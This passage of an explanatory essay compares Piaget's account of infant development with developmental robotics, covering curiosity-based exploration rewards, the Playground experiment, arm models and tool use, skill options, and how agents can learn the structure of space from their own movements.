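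| Lamp | Error of the average prediction | Recent progress | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06 |
| Always lit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that seeks prediction error will watch the random lamp forever and leave the alternating lamp because its predictions of that lamp are improving. A robot that seeks progress or disagreement will watch the alternating lamp until it can predict it, and will then need something new to watch. Seeking disagreement has a flaw, because the predictors' outputs also differ for the random lamp until each predictor has seen enough of it.

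Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that this problem may be dangerous for a real robot. A robot that seeks prediction error might run into a wall again and again because it cannot predict exactly how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require far more information about the robot and the wall than the robot has.

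They also found a problem with the simplest way of measuring progress, which compares the robot's latest errors with the errors just before them. Suppose the robot turns from the random lamp to the one that is always lit. Its error falls from 0.25 to 0, which looks like much more progress than the 0.09 it made on the alternating lamp, although the robot has learned nothing. A robot that uses this measure may keep switching between activities for no good reason.

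Oudeyer and colleagues' algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, solves this problem by comparing errors only in similar situations. It sorts the robot's experiences into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. According to Johnston, a region can hold at most 250 examples. The robot then favours actions in regions where its prediction error is falling fastest.

This rule is close to Piaget's principle of moderate novelty. The robot makes no progress in familiar situations, because it already predicts them well, or in situations that are too difficult, because its error does not fall. Oudeyer and colleagues credit the idea of intermediate novelty to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne and relate it to Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of "flow". However, a robot must try something several times to measure its progress, whereas an infant can be interested in a pleat at first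 sight.

### The Playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues tested their algorithm on a Sony AIBO robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and a hanging one it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite or strike with a foreleg. It learned to predict what its sensors would register after each action, and it received no reward for playing with a toy correctly.

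Oudeyer and colleagues report that the robot started with what was easy to learn and gradually moved on to harder things, avoiding situations where it could learn nothing. It began with disorganised movements and then concentrated on one kind of action at a time, mostly without aiming at the toys. Next it aimed at the toys, but didn't yet choose the right action for each. Finally, it matched its actions to the toys, biting the one it could bite and hitting the one it could hit.

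The researchers did not program this sequence, so the experiment shows that a single reward can produce an orderly progression from simple to more complex activities. But they gave the robot biting and striking as ready-made actions, whereas Laurent had to learn to get his hand to his mouth. The order also depends on the toys and actions they chose, since the robot favors an activity only while it can make progress at it.

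Oudeyer and Kaplan applied the same idea to language in *Discovering communication* (2006). They placed a progress-seeking robot among objects that communicated and objects that did not, to explore the hypothesis that children discover communication through play.

### Which rewards build useful world models

If curiosity helps infants learn about the world, a curious program should end up with a better world model than one that acts at random. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues tested this with 24 rewards, which they divided into three families:

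- Nine curiosity rewards depend on predictions. They include prediction error, learning progress and disagreement.
- Four entropy rewards favour situations that the program has rarely visited, even if it can already predict them.
- Eleven competency rewards favour actions with reliably distinguishable results.

All 24 programs used DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its behaviour on sequences generated by that model. Each reward affected the world model only by changing what experience the program collected, so differences between the models reflected differences in exploration. The programs explored for one million steps when controlling simulated bodies and five million in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools. Keller and colleagues also repeated many of the tests with two versions of the model that do not reconstruct observations.

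The first test was whether a program could learn a new task entirely inside its world model, without practising the task itself. The curiosity family did best. On 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies using joint sensors and the like, many programs matched one trained on the task with its usual reward. In Craftax, where the programs learned from images, the best reached only 51% of the performance of a program trained with the usual reward. Rewarding simple prediction error worked particularly well there, while many entropy and competency rewards led to results no better than acting at random.

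The second test allowed some practice. On Craftax, the best result came from Never Give Up, a curiosity reward that multiplies two measures of novelty, which are how different a situation is from recent ones and how unfamiliar it is over the program's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, a program that had explored with this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The latter needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. But the first program had also used five million steps to explore, so it needed more experience overall for a single task. Exploration saves experience only if the program can reuse the model for several tasks.

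Keller and colleagues also averaged the gain from exploration over nine settings, pairing each of three tasks (Craftax and two versions of a walking task) with each of the three types of world model. The gain is the improvement over starting from scratch after the same amount of practice, as a percentage of the score of a program trained on the task.

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
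| Proto-RL, distance from past situations in learned features | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Lifetime novelty alone | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in separately learned features | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| A variant of APT, also distance from past situations | Entropy | −1.7% |

Curiosity rewards were the strongest group of rewards, but an entropy reward produced the largest gain here. More complicated curiosity rewards were often no better than simple ones. The best reward depended on the environment, the sensors and the type of world model. When the programs controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, one opened the microwave every time, but none could open a hinged cabinet.

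Learning progress was among the 24 rewards, but Keller and colleagues do not report it as a top performer in any test. Their version compares the current model with a slow copy whose weights move 0.05% of the way toward the current model's at each update, so the copy lags by roughly 2,000 updates. None of the tests was built around a distraction like the random lamp, so they provide little evidence about the problem that learning progress was designed to solve. The success of simple prediction error in these tests may not carry over to a robot in an ordinary room.

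### Reproducing an effect and seeking novelty

A circular reaction begins as an attempt to reproduce an effect, whereas most curiosity rewards lead a program to seek something new. The infants in Tajikistan kicked more in each block, although the mobile was presumably becoming easier to predict. If prediction error had been their only reward, they should have begun to lose interest. They may have liked watching the mobile move or being able to move it. But familiarity does eventually reduce repetition. When Lucienne, at nearly eight months, saw a doll she had swung many times, she only opened and closed her hands or shook her legs briefly.

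Some competency rewards are closer to secondary circular reactions. One of them, empowerment, measures how much control a program has over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the program's choice of action can carry about the result:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action A in situation s, and S′ is the next situation. Suppose the rattle shakes whenever Laurent moves his arm and never when he keeps it still. His two choices then have two distinguishable results, so his empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. It falls to zero if someone cuts the string, and it is also zero for the random lamp, which he cannot influence. But empowerment measures the control available to Laurent, so he would have 1 bit even if he never shook the rattle.

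In skill discovery, another kind of competency reward, the program receives an arbitrary label, such as "skill 7", and is rewarded if a second network can identify the label from what the program does. The program therefore has to produce recognisably similar results each time it receives the same label, though the results need not be interesting. In Keller and colleagues' experiments with images, competency rewards did much worse than curiosity rewards. They suspect that the information competency rewards depend on is hard to estimate from images, so the result is weak evidence against learning by reproducing effects.

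Learning progress best matches Laurent's dropping game. A program that seeks progress would repeat a drop while its predictions improved and then try another position, much as Laurent did. A program that seeks only unvisited situations would gain little from dropping the swan on the pillow again.

| Reward | Nearest circular reaction | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Skill discovery | Primary if the program senses only its own body, secondary if it also senses other things | Results must be distinguishable, not interesting |
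| Empowerment | Secondary | Rewards available control, even if the program does not use it |
| Prediction error | Tertiary | Can get stuck on noise |
| Learning progress | Tertiary | Needs repeated trials before it can detect interest |
| Disagreement | Tertiary | Can lose interest before seeing the result |
| Entropy and novelty | Tertiary, but only the varying of actions | The result need not teach the program anything |

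These rewards also separate exploration from practical goals, which Piaget did not think infants do. He wrote that even a child performing an "experiment in order to see" has some practical result in view, and that the pursuit of truth for its own sake comes only with later thought.

Adults also combine pursuing a goal with gathering information. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, October 2026) presents recordings of 64 people who thought aloud while playing computer games without being told the rules or the aim. In 144 completed games, 47.2% of actions only pursued a goal, 9.1% only gathered information, and 28.4% did both, so about three-quarters of the actions that gathered information also pursued a goal.

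Liu and colleagues compared these players with AI agents based on large language models, using only games the agents had also completed. They classified the reasons for gathering information as follows.

| Reason | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
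| More than one of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

The human players explored without a hypothesis much more often than the agents did, although some of the agents' mixed cases may include such exploration. Only about a tenth of the players' information-gathering followed up a surprise, the behaviour that prediction error rewards most directly. But the players were adults who already knew a great deal about games, and they had to put their reasons into words, which infants cannot do.

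## Joining schemas: eye, hand, body and tools in infants and robots

Circular reactions give infants separate skills, such as looking, grasping and striking, but most useful actions combine them. An infant has to guide the hand by sight to reach for a toy, and has to move an obstacle first if the toy is behind one. Piaget tried to explain how infants learn to combine their schemas, and robotics researchers have worked on similar problems.

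### How looking and grasping become one schema

At two months and seven days, Laurent held a sheet, let it go and took hold of it again, but he could not yet grasp things that he saw. Infants start to do this at around four and a half months on average, though the age varies a lot. In *Le développement de la notion d'objet*, the opening chapter of his book on how infants construct reality, Piaget notes that when infants grasp something out of view, they then also bring it in front of their eyes.

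Piaget called this joining of schemas reciprocal assimilation. Infants begin to look at what they grasp and to grasp what they see. He thought this happened because infants try to apply each schema to everything they meet. Looking and hearing join even earlier. At two months and six days, Laurent found an electric kettle with his eyes when Piaget moved its lid. When the noise stopped, Laurent looked at Piaget for a moment and then back at the silent kettle.

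Piaget thought Laurent was simply trying to see what he heard. He did not conclude that Laurent knew of a single object that could be both seen and heard. But he believed that joining schemas helps infants to build a world of objects. He wrote that as schemas assimilate one another, the connections among them grow tighter, and so do the connections among the things infants apply them to. A rattle, for example, becomes something to see, hear, hold and shake. These observations do not rule out the simpler explanation that infants learn which sights, sounds and feelings occur together.

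Newborns are a bigger problem for Piaget's account. Mounoud (2012), in *No new skills without existing skills*, cites experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which newborns looked at an object, stretched an arm towards it, and opened and closed the hand. This suggests that looking and reaching are already connected at birth. Mounoud, a psychologist at the University of Geneva, argues that Piaget often played down the complexity of inherited behaviour because he feared it would imply that knowledge is present from the start. Mounoud thinks infants break their early reaching into separate parts and then recombine these under voluntary control, until at about 12 months they grasp much as adults do. If this is right, infants do construct the skill, but they build it from looking and reaching that are already connected.

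### One schema as a means to another

When his son Laurent was six months old, Piaget held out a matchbox and put his other hand in the way. Laurent reached over and around the hand but never tried to move it, and ended up waving angrily at the box. He did the same in several more tests that month. At seven months and 13 days, he suddenly hit Piaget's hand as if to lower it, and took the box. Piaget then blocked the way with a cushion soft enough to show the marks of blows, and Laurent struck it down until he could get past.

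Laurent had been hitting hanging objects since he was four months old just to make them swing, but now he used hitting as a means to grasping. Ginsburg and Opper list three conditions that Piaget required before he would call such behaviour intentional. The infant must have the goal in mind from the beginning, an obstacle must block the direct approach, and the infant must use one schema to remove the obstacle and another to deal with the goal. The rattle on a string did not qualify, because Laurent discovered by accident that he could shake it and only then made this his goal.

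Piaget also emphasised that the striking schema had become "mobile", meaning that Laurent could apply it to a hand or a cushion as well as to hanging toys. Laurent's originality lay in combining two schemas that he already had and hardly changed.

### Forward and inverse models of an arm

A robot that reaches for what it sees has to know how its commands change what its camera records. Suppose a robot arm moves in a flat plane and has two links, each 30 centimetres long. The shoulder turns the upper arm to an angle θ₁ from the horizontal, and the elbow bends the forearm by a further angle θ₂. The position of the hand, in centimetres from the shoulder, is

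x = 30 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 30 sin θ₁ + 30 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The robot does not have these equations. Instead, it sends random commands to its joints and records where the hand goes, a procedure that engineers call motor babbling. It might collect these records:

| Shoulder angle θ₁ | Elbow angle θ₂ | Hand position (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | (60, 0) |
| 0° | 90° | (30, 30) |
| 45° | 0° | (42.4, 42.4) |
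| 90° | −90° | (30, 30) |

A network can use many such records to learn a forward model, which predicts the sensed result of a command. This is a world model that covers only the robot's own body. The robot can also learn an inverse model, which takes a goal, such as a hand position, and returns a command that achieves it.

The inverse model is harder to learn because a goal can have more than one solution. In the table, two postures put the hand at (30, 30). A network trained to minimise squared error will output their average, just as it would predict grey for a pixel that could be either black or white. The average posture has a shoulder angle of 45° and an elbow angle of 0°, which puts the hand at (42.4, 42.4), about 18 centimetres from the target.

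The robot can avoid this mistake by using the forward model to make small corrections to its present posture. Suppose the joints are at 0° and 90°, and the target is 1 centimetre above the hand. The robot tests small changes in the forward model and finds that turning the shoulder by 1° moves the hand about 0.52 centimetres up and 0.52 to the left, while bending the elbow back by 1° moves it about 0.52 centimetres to the right. Turning the shoulder and bending the elbow back by 1.9° each therefore raises the hand by 1 centimetre and cancels the sideways movement. The robot searches only near its present posture, so the other solution does not interfere.

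These models resemble the two halves of reciprocal assimilation. The forward model relates a movement of the hand to what the eye will see, and the inverse model relates what the eye sees to a movement of the hand. But an engineer decided to connect the robot's camera with its joints, and Piaget wanted to explain why infants connect looking with grasping at all. A babbling robot starts with no connection between eye and hand, so it is closer to the newborn Piaget described than to the one Mounoud describes.

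Random babbling works well only for simple bodies. If each joint has ten settings, a two-joint arm has 100 postures, but a body with 25 joints has 10²⁵. A robot with many joints therefore needs a way to limit which movements it tries, such as curiosity or a restriction on which joints it can move.

### Extending the body to a tool

In 2007, the roboticist Alexander Stoytchev described a robot that starts with motor babbling, learns a model of its own body and extends this model to tools. By Johnston's account, the model consists of many "body icons", each of which pairs a set of joint positions with what the robot senses in that posture:

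(θᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here θᵢ might be the two joint angles and Vᵢ the place where the hand appears in the camera image. To reach a place, the robot can look for icons whose Vᵢ matches that place and use their joint positions. Stoytchev also described how a robot can work out which visible points belong to the same part of its body by grouping points that move together.

The two-joint arm shows why a tool need not require a completely new body model. Suppose the robot holds a 20-centimetre stick in line with its forearm. The position of the tip is

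tip = hand + 20 × (cos(θ₁ + θ₂), sin(θ₁ + θ₂))

With the joints at 0° and 90°, the hand is at (30, 30) and the tip of the stick is at (30, 50). Everything the robot learned about moving its hand is still true, so it only has to learn where the tip is relative to the hand. It could do this by waving the stick a few times.

But reaching farther is only part of using a tool. Mounoud describes a tool as an intermediary that carries a person's action to an object and must suit that object. In one of his experiments, children aged four to eight had to get a small cube with a ring on top out of a narrow-necked bottle. He asked some of them what they would use before showing them any materials. Four-year-olds mostly suggested sticks. Five-year-olds suggested spoons and shovels, six-year-olds pincers or tongs, and seven- and eight-year-olds a fishing rod with a line and hook.

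The children had to reach the cube, hook it and pull it out. A stick solves only the problem of reaching, as does a body model that only moves the tip of the arm outwards. To hook the ring, a robot would also need a model of how the tool and the ring affect each other.

### Building skills from skills

Reinforcement learning can join skills using the options framework. An option is a skill with three parts: an initiation set of situations where the skill may start, a policy that chooses the movements, and a termination condition that determines when the skill ends. Laurent's solution to the matchbox problem could consist of two options.

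| Part | Strike | Grasp |
|---|---|---|
| May start when | Something within reach blocks the way | A toy is within reach and nothing blocks it |
| What it does | Swings the arm at the obstacle | Moves the hand to the toy and closes it |
| Ends when | The way is clear | The hand holds the toy |

The options fit together because "strike" ends in a situation where "grasp" can start. A program that already has both can learn the combination much faster than one that starts with single movements. Suppose a task requires six movements in the right order, and the program chooses among ten movements at each step. A random sequence of six succeeds, on average, once in a million attempts. If the program instead chooses among ten options, one of which carries out the first three movements and another the last three, a random pair succeeds once in 100 attempts.

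Several researchers have built programs that learn their own options. Johnston describes work from 2004 in which Andrew Barto and colleagues rewarded a program for surprising events. The program repeated whatever produced an event until the novelty wore off, and the researchers suggested that it could form options this way. In the same year, Bram Bakker and Jürgen Schmidhuber had a high-level policy choose subgoals while low-level policies learned to reach them. They reported that their program developed three levels of skill in a simulated office.

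An option resembles a Drescher schema, since its initiation set corresponds to the schema's context. But a Drescher schema predicts a result, while an option carries out a behaviour and needs a separate model to predict where it will lead. Options match Piaget's schemas least well on mobility. Laurent first struck toys to keep them swinging, and later struck a hand until it was out of the way. The movement was nearly the same, but the starting situation and the ending had both changed, so the options framework would normally treat these as two options. George Konidaris and Barto partly addressed this problem in 2007 by defining some options in terms of what the agent senses around it instead of the details of a particular task. Johnston reports that such options can transfer to new tasks.

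### Two robot studies based on Piaget

In *Incremental procedural and sensorimotor learning in cognitive humanoid robots*, Rossi, Berto and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid, Marta, to follow another robot with its gaze, modelling the training on Piaget's first three substages. Marta has 25 joints, but the experiment used only the two that turn its head, along with simulated eye movements. The experiment therefore tests how looking develops, but not how looking is joined with grasping.

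Marta learned with Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value Q for taking each action *a* in each situation *s*. After an action earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, the program updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available next. Rossi and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.9 and the discount γ, which determines how much future rewards count, to 0.99. Marta earned a point for adding something new to its memory and another for pointing its head or eyes at the most conspicuous thing in view. It lost ten points for falling over, exceeding the limits of its motors or having nothing conspicuous in view for several steps.

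| Substage | Camera image | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 64 pixels | Ten coarse movements of the head and eyes | Watches the other robot nearby but loses it at the sides |
| 2 | 128 × 128 pixels | Finer movements and an incentive to try new actions | Controls its movements better but still loses the other robot |
| 3 | 256 × 256 pixels | Seven attention actions and a reward for finding a chosen feature | Follows the other robot even when it leaves the field of view |

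Marta's reward in the third substage peaked at about 500 when it kept what it had learned in earlier substages, compared with about 200 when it started the third substage from scratch. Rossi and colleagues conclude that reusing earlier knowledge is essential.

The result shows that earlier learning helped, but not that Piaget's sequence was responsible. Each substage allowed up to 200 training episodes of 500 actions, so the robot that kept its knowledge had also practised for longer. A better control would give another robot the same amount of practice without dividing it into substages. The designers also contributed a great deal to the final success, because four of the seven actions they added in the third substage turn the head towards whatever is most conspicuous, which is most of what the task requires.

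In 2007, Mark Lee and colleagues tested a more general way of organising development. As Johnston describes their method, a robot acts under restrictions until it stops discovering anything new, and the program then lifts a restriction. The robot might begin with large movements of its limbs, go on to touch and vision, and learn fine movements last. This avoids searching all the postures of a complex body at once. The robot's progress determines when it moves on, but the designers choose the order, so the order is not evidence that robots develop as infants do.

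### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Most of the best-known robots of 2025 and 2026 learned very differently, by imitating people. Engineers usually start with a large network already trained on text, images or video. People then operate robots by remote control while recording the camera images and commands, and the network learns to produce the command the person gave in each situation. The robot does not have to discover that striking an obstacle clears the way, because a person has already demonstrated it.

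Two older Google systems illustrate the difference between learning from a robot's own attempts and learning from demonstrations. QT-Opt, from 2018, learned from about 580,000 grasps attempted by seven robots, and it grasped unfamiliar objects in 96% of its attempts. RT-1, from 2022, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations that people recorded over 17 months. It carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones.

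The success rates are not directly comparable because the tasks differed, but RT-1 learned more than 700 instructions from less than a quarter as many recordings as QT-Opt used for one skill. QT-Opt's advantage is that nobody had to steer the robots. However, its designers gave it a task and rewarded it for success, so it was practising rather than playing, unlike the robot dog in the Playground experiment.

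Some newer systems combine the two methods. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which learns first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts and human corrections. The company reported that this further training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour.

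### Why developmental robotics stayed small

Developmental robotics showed that a robot can learn a usable model of its body from its own movements, extend that model to a tool, and build new skills from old ones. But its experiments mostly involved a few joints, simple scenes and skills far below those of current robots. One reason is that exploration takes a lot of robot time, and most random movements accomplish nothing. Another is that researchers often had to design new sensors, actions or rewards for each stage, as Rossi and colleagues did, so more robots or data would not have produced more skills. Rossi and colleagues also say that a lack of standard experiments made results difficult to compare and build on.

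Johnston defends the approach by arguing that programmers cannot prepare a robot for every situation, and that a robot that builds its own knowledge could keep learning throughout its life and acquire common sense. This argument is strong against programming robots by hand, but weaker against training them on demonstrations, since robots trained that way can already handle some situations nobody prepared them for. Johnston also quotes the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, who predicted in 1999 that the field would spend the following decades on constructivism, meaning machines that create their own features. Neural networks now create their own features, but the robots that use them learn mostly from data that people collected.

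The defenders' case is stronger when something about the robot changes. If a motor weakens or a person hands the robot an unfamiliar tool, a robot with a forward model can notice that its predictions are wrong and correct the model by moving around. A network that only copies human commands has no separate prediction to compare with what happens. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a person whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently without having to think about it. He attributes this to a general model of the body in the nervous system.

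Current world models predict much more than the robot's own body and often learn mainly from video, as Meta's V-JEPA 2 did before it controlled robot arms.

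## Learning space from one's own movements

The robot with the two-joint arm described earlier was given a flat, regular space, because an engineer recorded the position of its hand as two numbers, *x* and *y*. It only had to learn how its joints moved the hand within that space. According to Piaget, infants have no such space at first. What they see keeps changing, and they cannot tell whether a thing has moved or has itself changed.

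### The group of displacements

Piaget based his account of space on the work of the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described movements in space as a "group". In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that fit together in a certain way. Movements around a room are an example:

- Two movements in a row amount to one movement. Going from the chair to the table and then to the door has the same result as going from the chair to the door.
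- Staying put counts as a movement.
- For every movement, there is another that undoes it.
- Different routes can lead to the same place. Going straight from the chair to the door and then to the window ends in the same place as going to the table and then straight to the window.

Mathematicians write the last property as (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). The order of the movements can still matter. Turning left and then stepping forward leads to a different place from stepping forward and then turning left.

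Piaget thought infants acquire this group gradually. He assigns four kinds of group to the six substages in the chapter headings of the French edition (Centre Jean Piaget text).

| Group | Substage | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 1–2 | The infant's movements fit together, but the infant is not aware of it | Lucienne, at three months, keeps looking away from her father and back to him |
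| Subjective | 3 | The infant relates the movements of things only to his or her own actions and point of view | A baby given a bottle the wrong way round does not turn it, having no idea that it has another side |
| Objective | Begins in 4, established in 5 | The infant relates the movements of things to one another | A baby moves a toy away and brings it back |
| Representative | 6 | The group includes movements that are out of sight | A child whose ball has rolled under a sofa walks around the furniture to the other side |

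By the end of infancy, children can find their way around things, but Piaget thought they still had to learn to relate their own point of view to other people's. *From Sensori-motor Universe to Representation of the Child's World* (Piaget, 1955) describes a task in which children had to show what a doll would see from various positions in a model of three mountains. Those aged four to six chose the view from their own position instead. Until about seven, children also believed that the moon followed them as they walked.

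### Poincaré's test for a change of place

When an object changes its position or its state, for example its colour, the observer receives only a change in sensation. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré proposed that the object has changed position if the observer can cancel the change in sensation by moving, and has changed state otherwise.

Suppose an eye with five light sensors in a row is looking at a small object that is half bright and half dim.

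| What happens | Sensor readings | Readings after the eye moves one place to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0, 5, 2, 0, 0 | |
| The object moves one place to the right | 0, 0, 5, 2, 0 | 0, 5, 2, 0, 0 |
| The bright half dims from 5 to 3 | 0, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 |

If the eye can restore its original readings by following an object, the object has changed position. If a reading changes from 5 to 3 and no eye movement can bring back the 5, the object has changed state.

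Suppose a different object produces the readings 0, 1, 4, 0, 0. When it moves one place to the right, the readings become 0, 0, 1, 4, 0. These numbers have nothing in common with those for the first object, but the same eye movement cancels both changes. Poincaré argued that this shared correction is our only reason for calling the two changes the same displacement.

He concluded that a being could never form the idea of space if it could not move, or if its movements were involuntary or unaccompanied by any sensation. Forming the idea also requires solid objects, because a being cannot use its own movements to cancel those of an object that changes shape as it moves.

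Poincaré and Piaget disagreed about how much of this infants have to construct. Poincaré thought that we learn "very soon" to distinguish changes of position from changes of state. He also thought that the general idea of a group already exists in the mind, at least potentially, and that experience helps us choose which group to use. Piaget thought that infants have to construct the group itself, which takes them more than a year.

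The test also has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the infant can already separate the object from its background. If the object moves but the wall behind it does not, following the object restores the object's image but shifts the wall's. This requirement fits Piaget's view that infants construct objects and space together. Second, some actions can cancel changes of state. If the light in the room halves, the readings in the example fall to 0, 2.5, 1, 0, 0. An eye that could open its pupil at will to let in twice as much light would restore them, although nothing had moved. Poincaré said that the correcting movement must shift the sense organs as a whole, but a learner that knows nothing about its body cannot tell which movements do that.

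### Counting the dimensions of space

A century later, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure that a program can carry out without knowing what its sensors measure or what its motors move. The program counts the independent ways in which its sensations can change in three situations: when only the body moves (*m*), when only the environment changes (*e*), and when both change (*b*). The number of independent changes that the body can cancel is then

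d = m + e − b

The formula works because a change that either the body or the environment can produce counts in both *m* and *e* but only once in *b*. For example, suppose a camera can slide along a rail, and a lamp in front of it can slide and change its brightness. The camera can change the image in one way, so m = 1, and the lamp can change it in two, so e = 2. Sliding the camera has the same effect on the image as sliding the lamp the opposite way, so together they can still change it in only two ways, and b = 2. Therefore d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, the correct dimension for a line.

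In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues later tested a more robust version on a simulated rat's head with 80 light sensors, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. The program received 300 scrambled inputs and sent 300 scrambled motor commands. In *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018) used a simpler simulation of a head with two eyes that could turn but not travel, surrounded by three lights that moved on a sphere.

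| Simulation | Body only (*m*) | Environment only (*e*) | Both (*b*) | Result (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat's head | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |
| Head that only turns | 9 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

Six is correct for the rat, because a solid body in three-dimensional space can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. The program also found commands that moved the rat's head rigidly, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

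But the number alone does not identify the space. The head turning in three-dimensional space gives a result of 3, the same as a body that can slide and turn on a flat floor. Philipona and colleagues planned to distinguish such cases by measuring how the effect of two movements depends on their order. A pupil under voluntary control causes another error. The documentation of *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms*, which recreates the 2003 simulations, notes that such a pupil should add a dimension because opening it compensates for dimmer light. For the camera on a rail, *d* would rise from 1 to 2.

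The method also needs unrealistically small movements. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the standard way of counting worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse for larger ones. A method designed for larger movements got neither *m* nor *b* right until the researchers changed how the head explored. The program also needs periods when only the environment moves and periods when only the body moves. Infants can't ensure the second kind, because although they can lie still, they can't keep other people still.

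### One displacement, many scenes

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, by Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), shows how a program can learn to recognise which displacement has just occurred, which it cannot do by counting dimensions alone. Their simplest simulated creature has a single light sensor that a muscle moves from side to side. The creature receives signals from the muscle but is not given the sensor's position.

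Suppose the muscle readings at four equally spaced positions are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The creature scans a scene, the whole scene shifts by one position, and the creature scans again. What it saw at muscle reading 0 now appears at 1, what it saw at 1 appears at 4, and what it saw at 4 appears at 9. The creature records these pairs:

0 → 1, 1 → 4, 4 → 9

The pairs are the same for any scene that shifts by one position, so they describe the displacement rather than the scene's contents. They also combine as elements of a group should. Applying them twice gives 0 → 4 and 1 → 9, the pairs for a shift of two positions.

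Terekhov and O'Regan simulated a two-dimensional version, with nine light sensors on a movable retina, and had it learn 8,281 such sets of pairs from scenes of 200 lights. It could then recognise the same displacement whether a circle, a square, a triangle or a star had moved. It could also recognise a position whatever route it had taken there, a property that Piaget associated with detours.

Their results also show how much the idea of space depends on the body. Because the retina could slide but not turn, the creature would treat position, but not orientation, as spatial. They describe another creature that lives in a world of sound and learns displacements in pitch. It would have something like a space even though nothing around it moves.

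### Space from predicting sensations

The programs above look for matching sensations because their designers told them to. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, asked whether a neural network would learn about space merely by predicting what it will sense. Their network has two parts:

h(t) = enc(m(t))

ŝ(t+1) = pred(h(t), h(t+1), s(t))

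Here *m(t)* is the motor setting and *s(t)* is the sensor reading. The encoder turns each motor setting into a short code *h*, and the predictor uses the codes for the present and next settings to predict the next sensor reading. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, with no term for space.

In one of their simulations, an arm with three joints moves a small colour camera in a horizontal plane around a room full of random objects. The camera always faces the same way. In another simulation, three motor values determine the position of a sensor on a two-dimensional grid. The researchers trained the network 50 times under each of three conditions.

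| When the surroundings move | What the codes capture |
|---|---|
| During each movement of the sensor | Almost nothing on the grid; roughly which positions are close together in the room |
| Never | Which positions are close together |
| Only between movements of the sensor | Which positions are close together and the relative distances between them |

The network learns which positions are close together because sensor readings are similar at nearby places. It can learn this only if the surroundings stay still while the sensor moves. To learn distances, it also needs the surroundings to shift between movements. For example, moving the camera from A to B might bring a lamp into the middle of the picture. After the whole room has shifted, moving from C to D might have the same effect. The network can predict both results with one rule if its codes for A and B differ in the same way as its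 codes for C and D.

Infants rarely see a whole room move, but Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz point out that moving the room is equivalent to moving the base of the arm in the opposite direction. An infant has much the same experience when a parent carries it to another spot and puts it down to look around. Infants who cannot crawl may therefore still get the kind of experience that the network needed.

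The codes represent the camera's position relative to the robot's base, but not the positions of objects relative to one another, which the researchers leave for later work. In Piaget's terms, the network has learned something closer to a subjective group than an objective one.

### Representations that move as the world moves

In 2018, Irina Higgins and colleagues used groups to define what makes a learned representation good. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, restate the definition and test it. Its central condition is

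f(g·w) = ρ(g)·f(w)

Here *w* is a state of the world, *g* is a movement, *f(w)* is the representation of that state, and *ρ(g)* is the corresponding operation on the representation. The condition means that moving and then computing the representation gives the same result as computing the representation and then applying the operation. The representation is "disentangled" if it also has separate parts for separate kinds of movement, such as one that changes with sideways movement and another that changes with vertical movement.

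Take a dot on a grid with four columns and four rows, each numbered from 0 to 3. The grid wraps around, so stepping right from column 3 leads to column 0. The representation could place the four columns at equal distances around a circle:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

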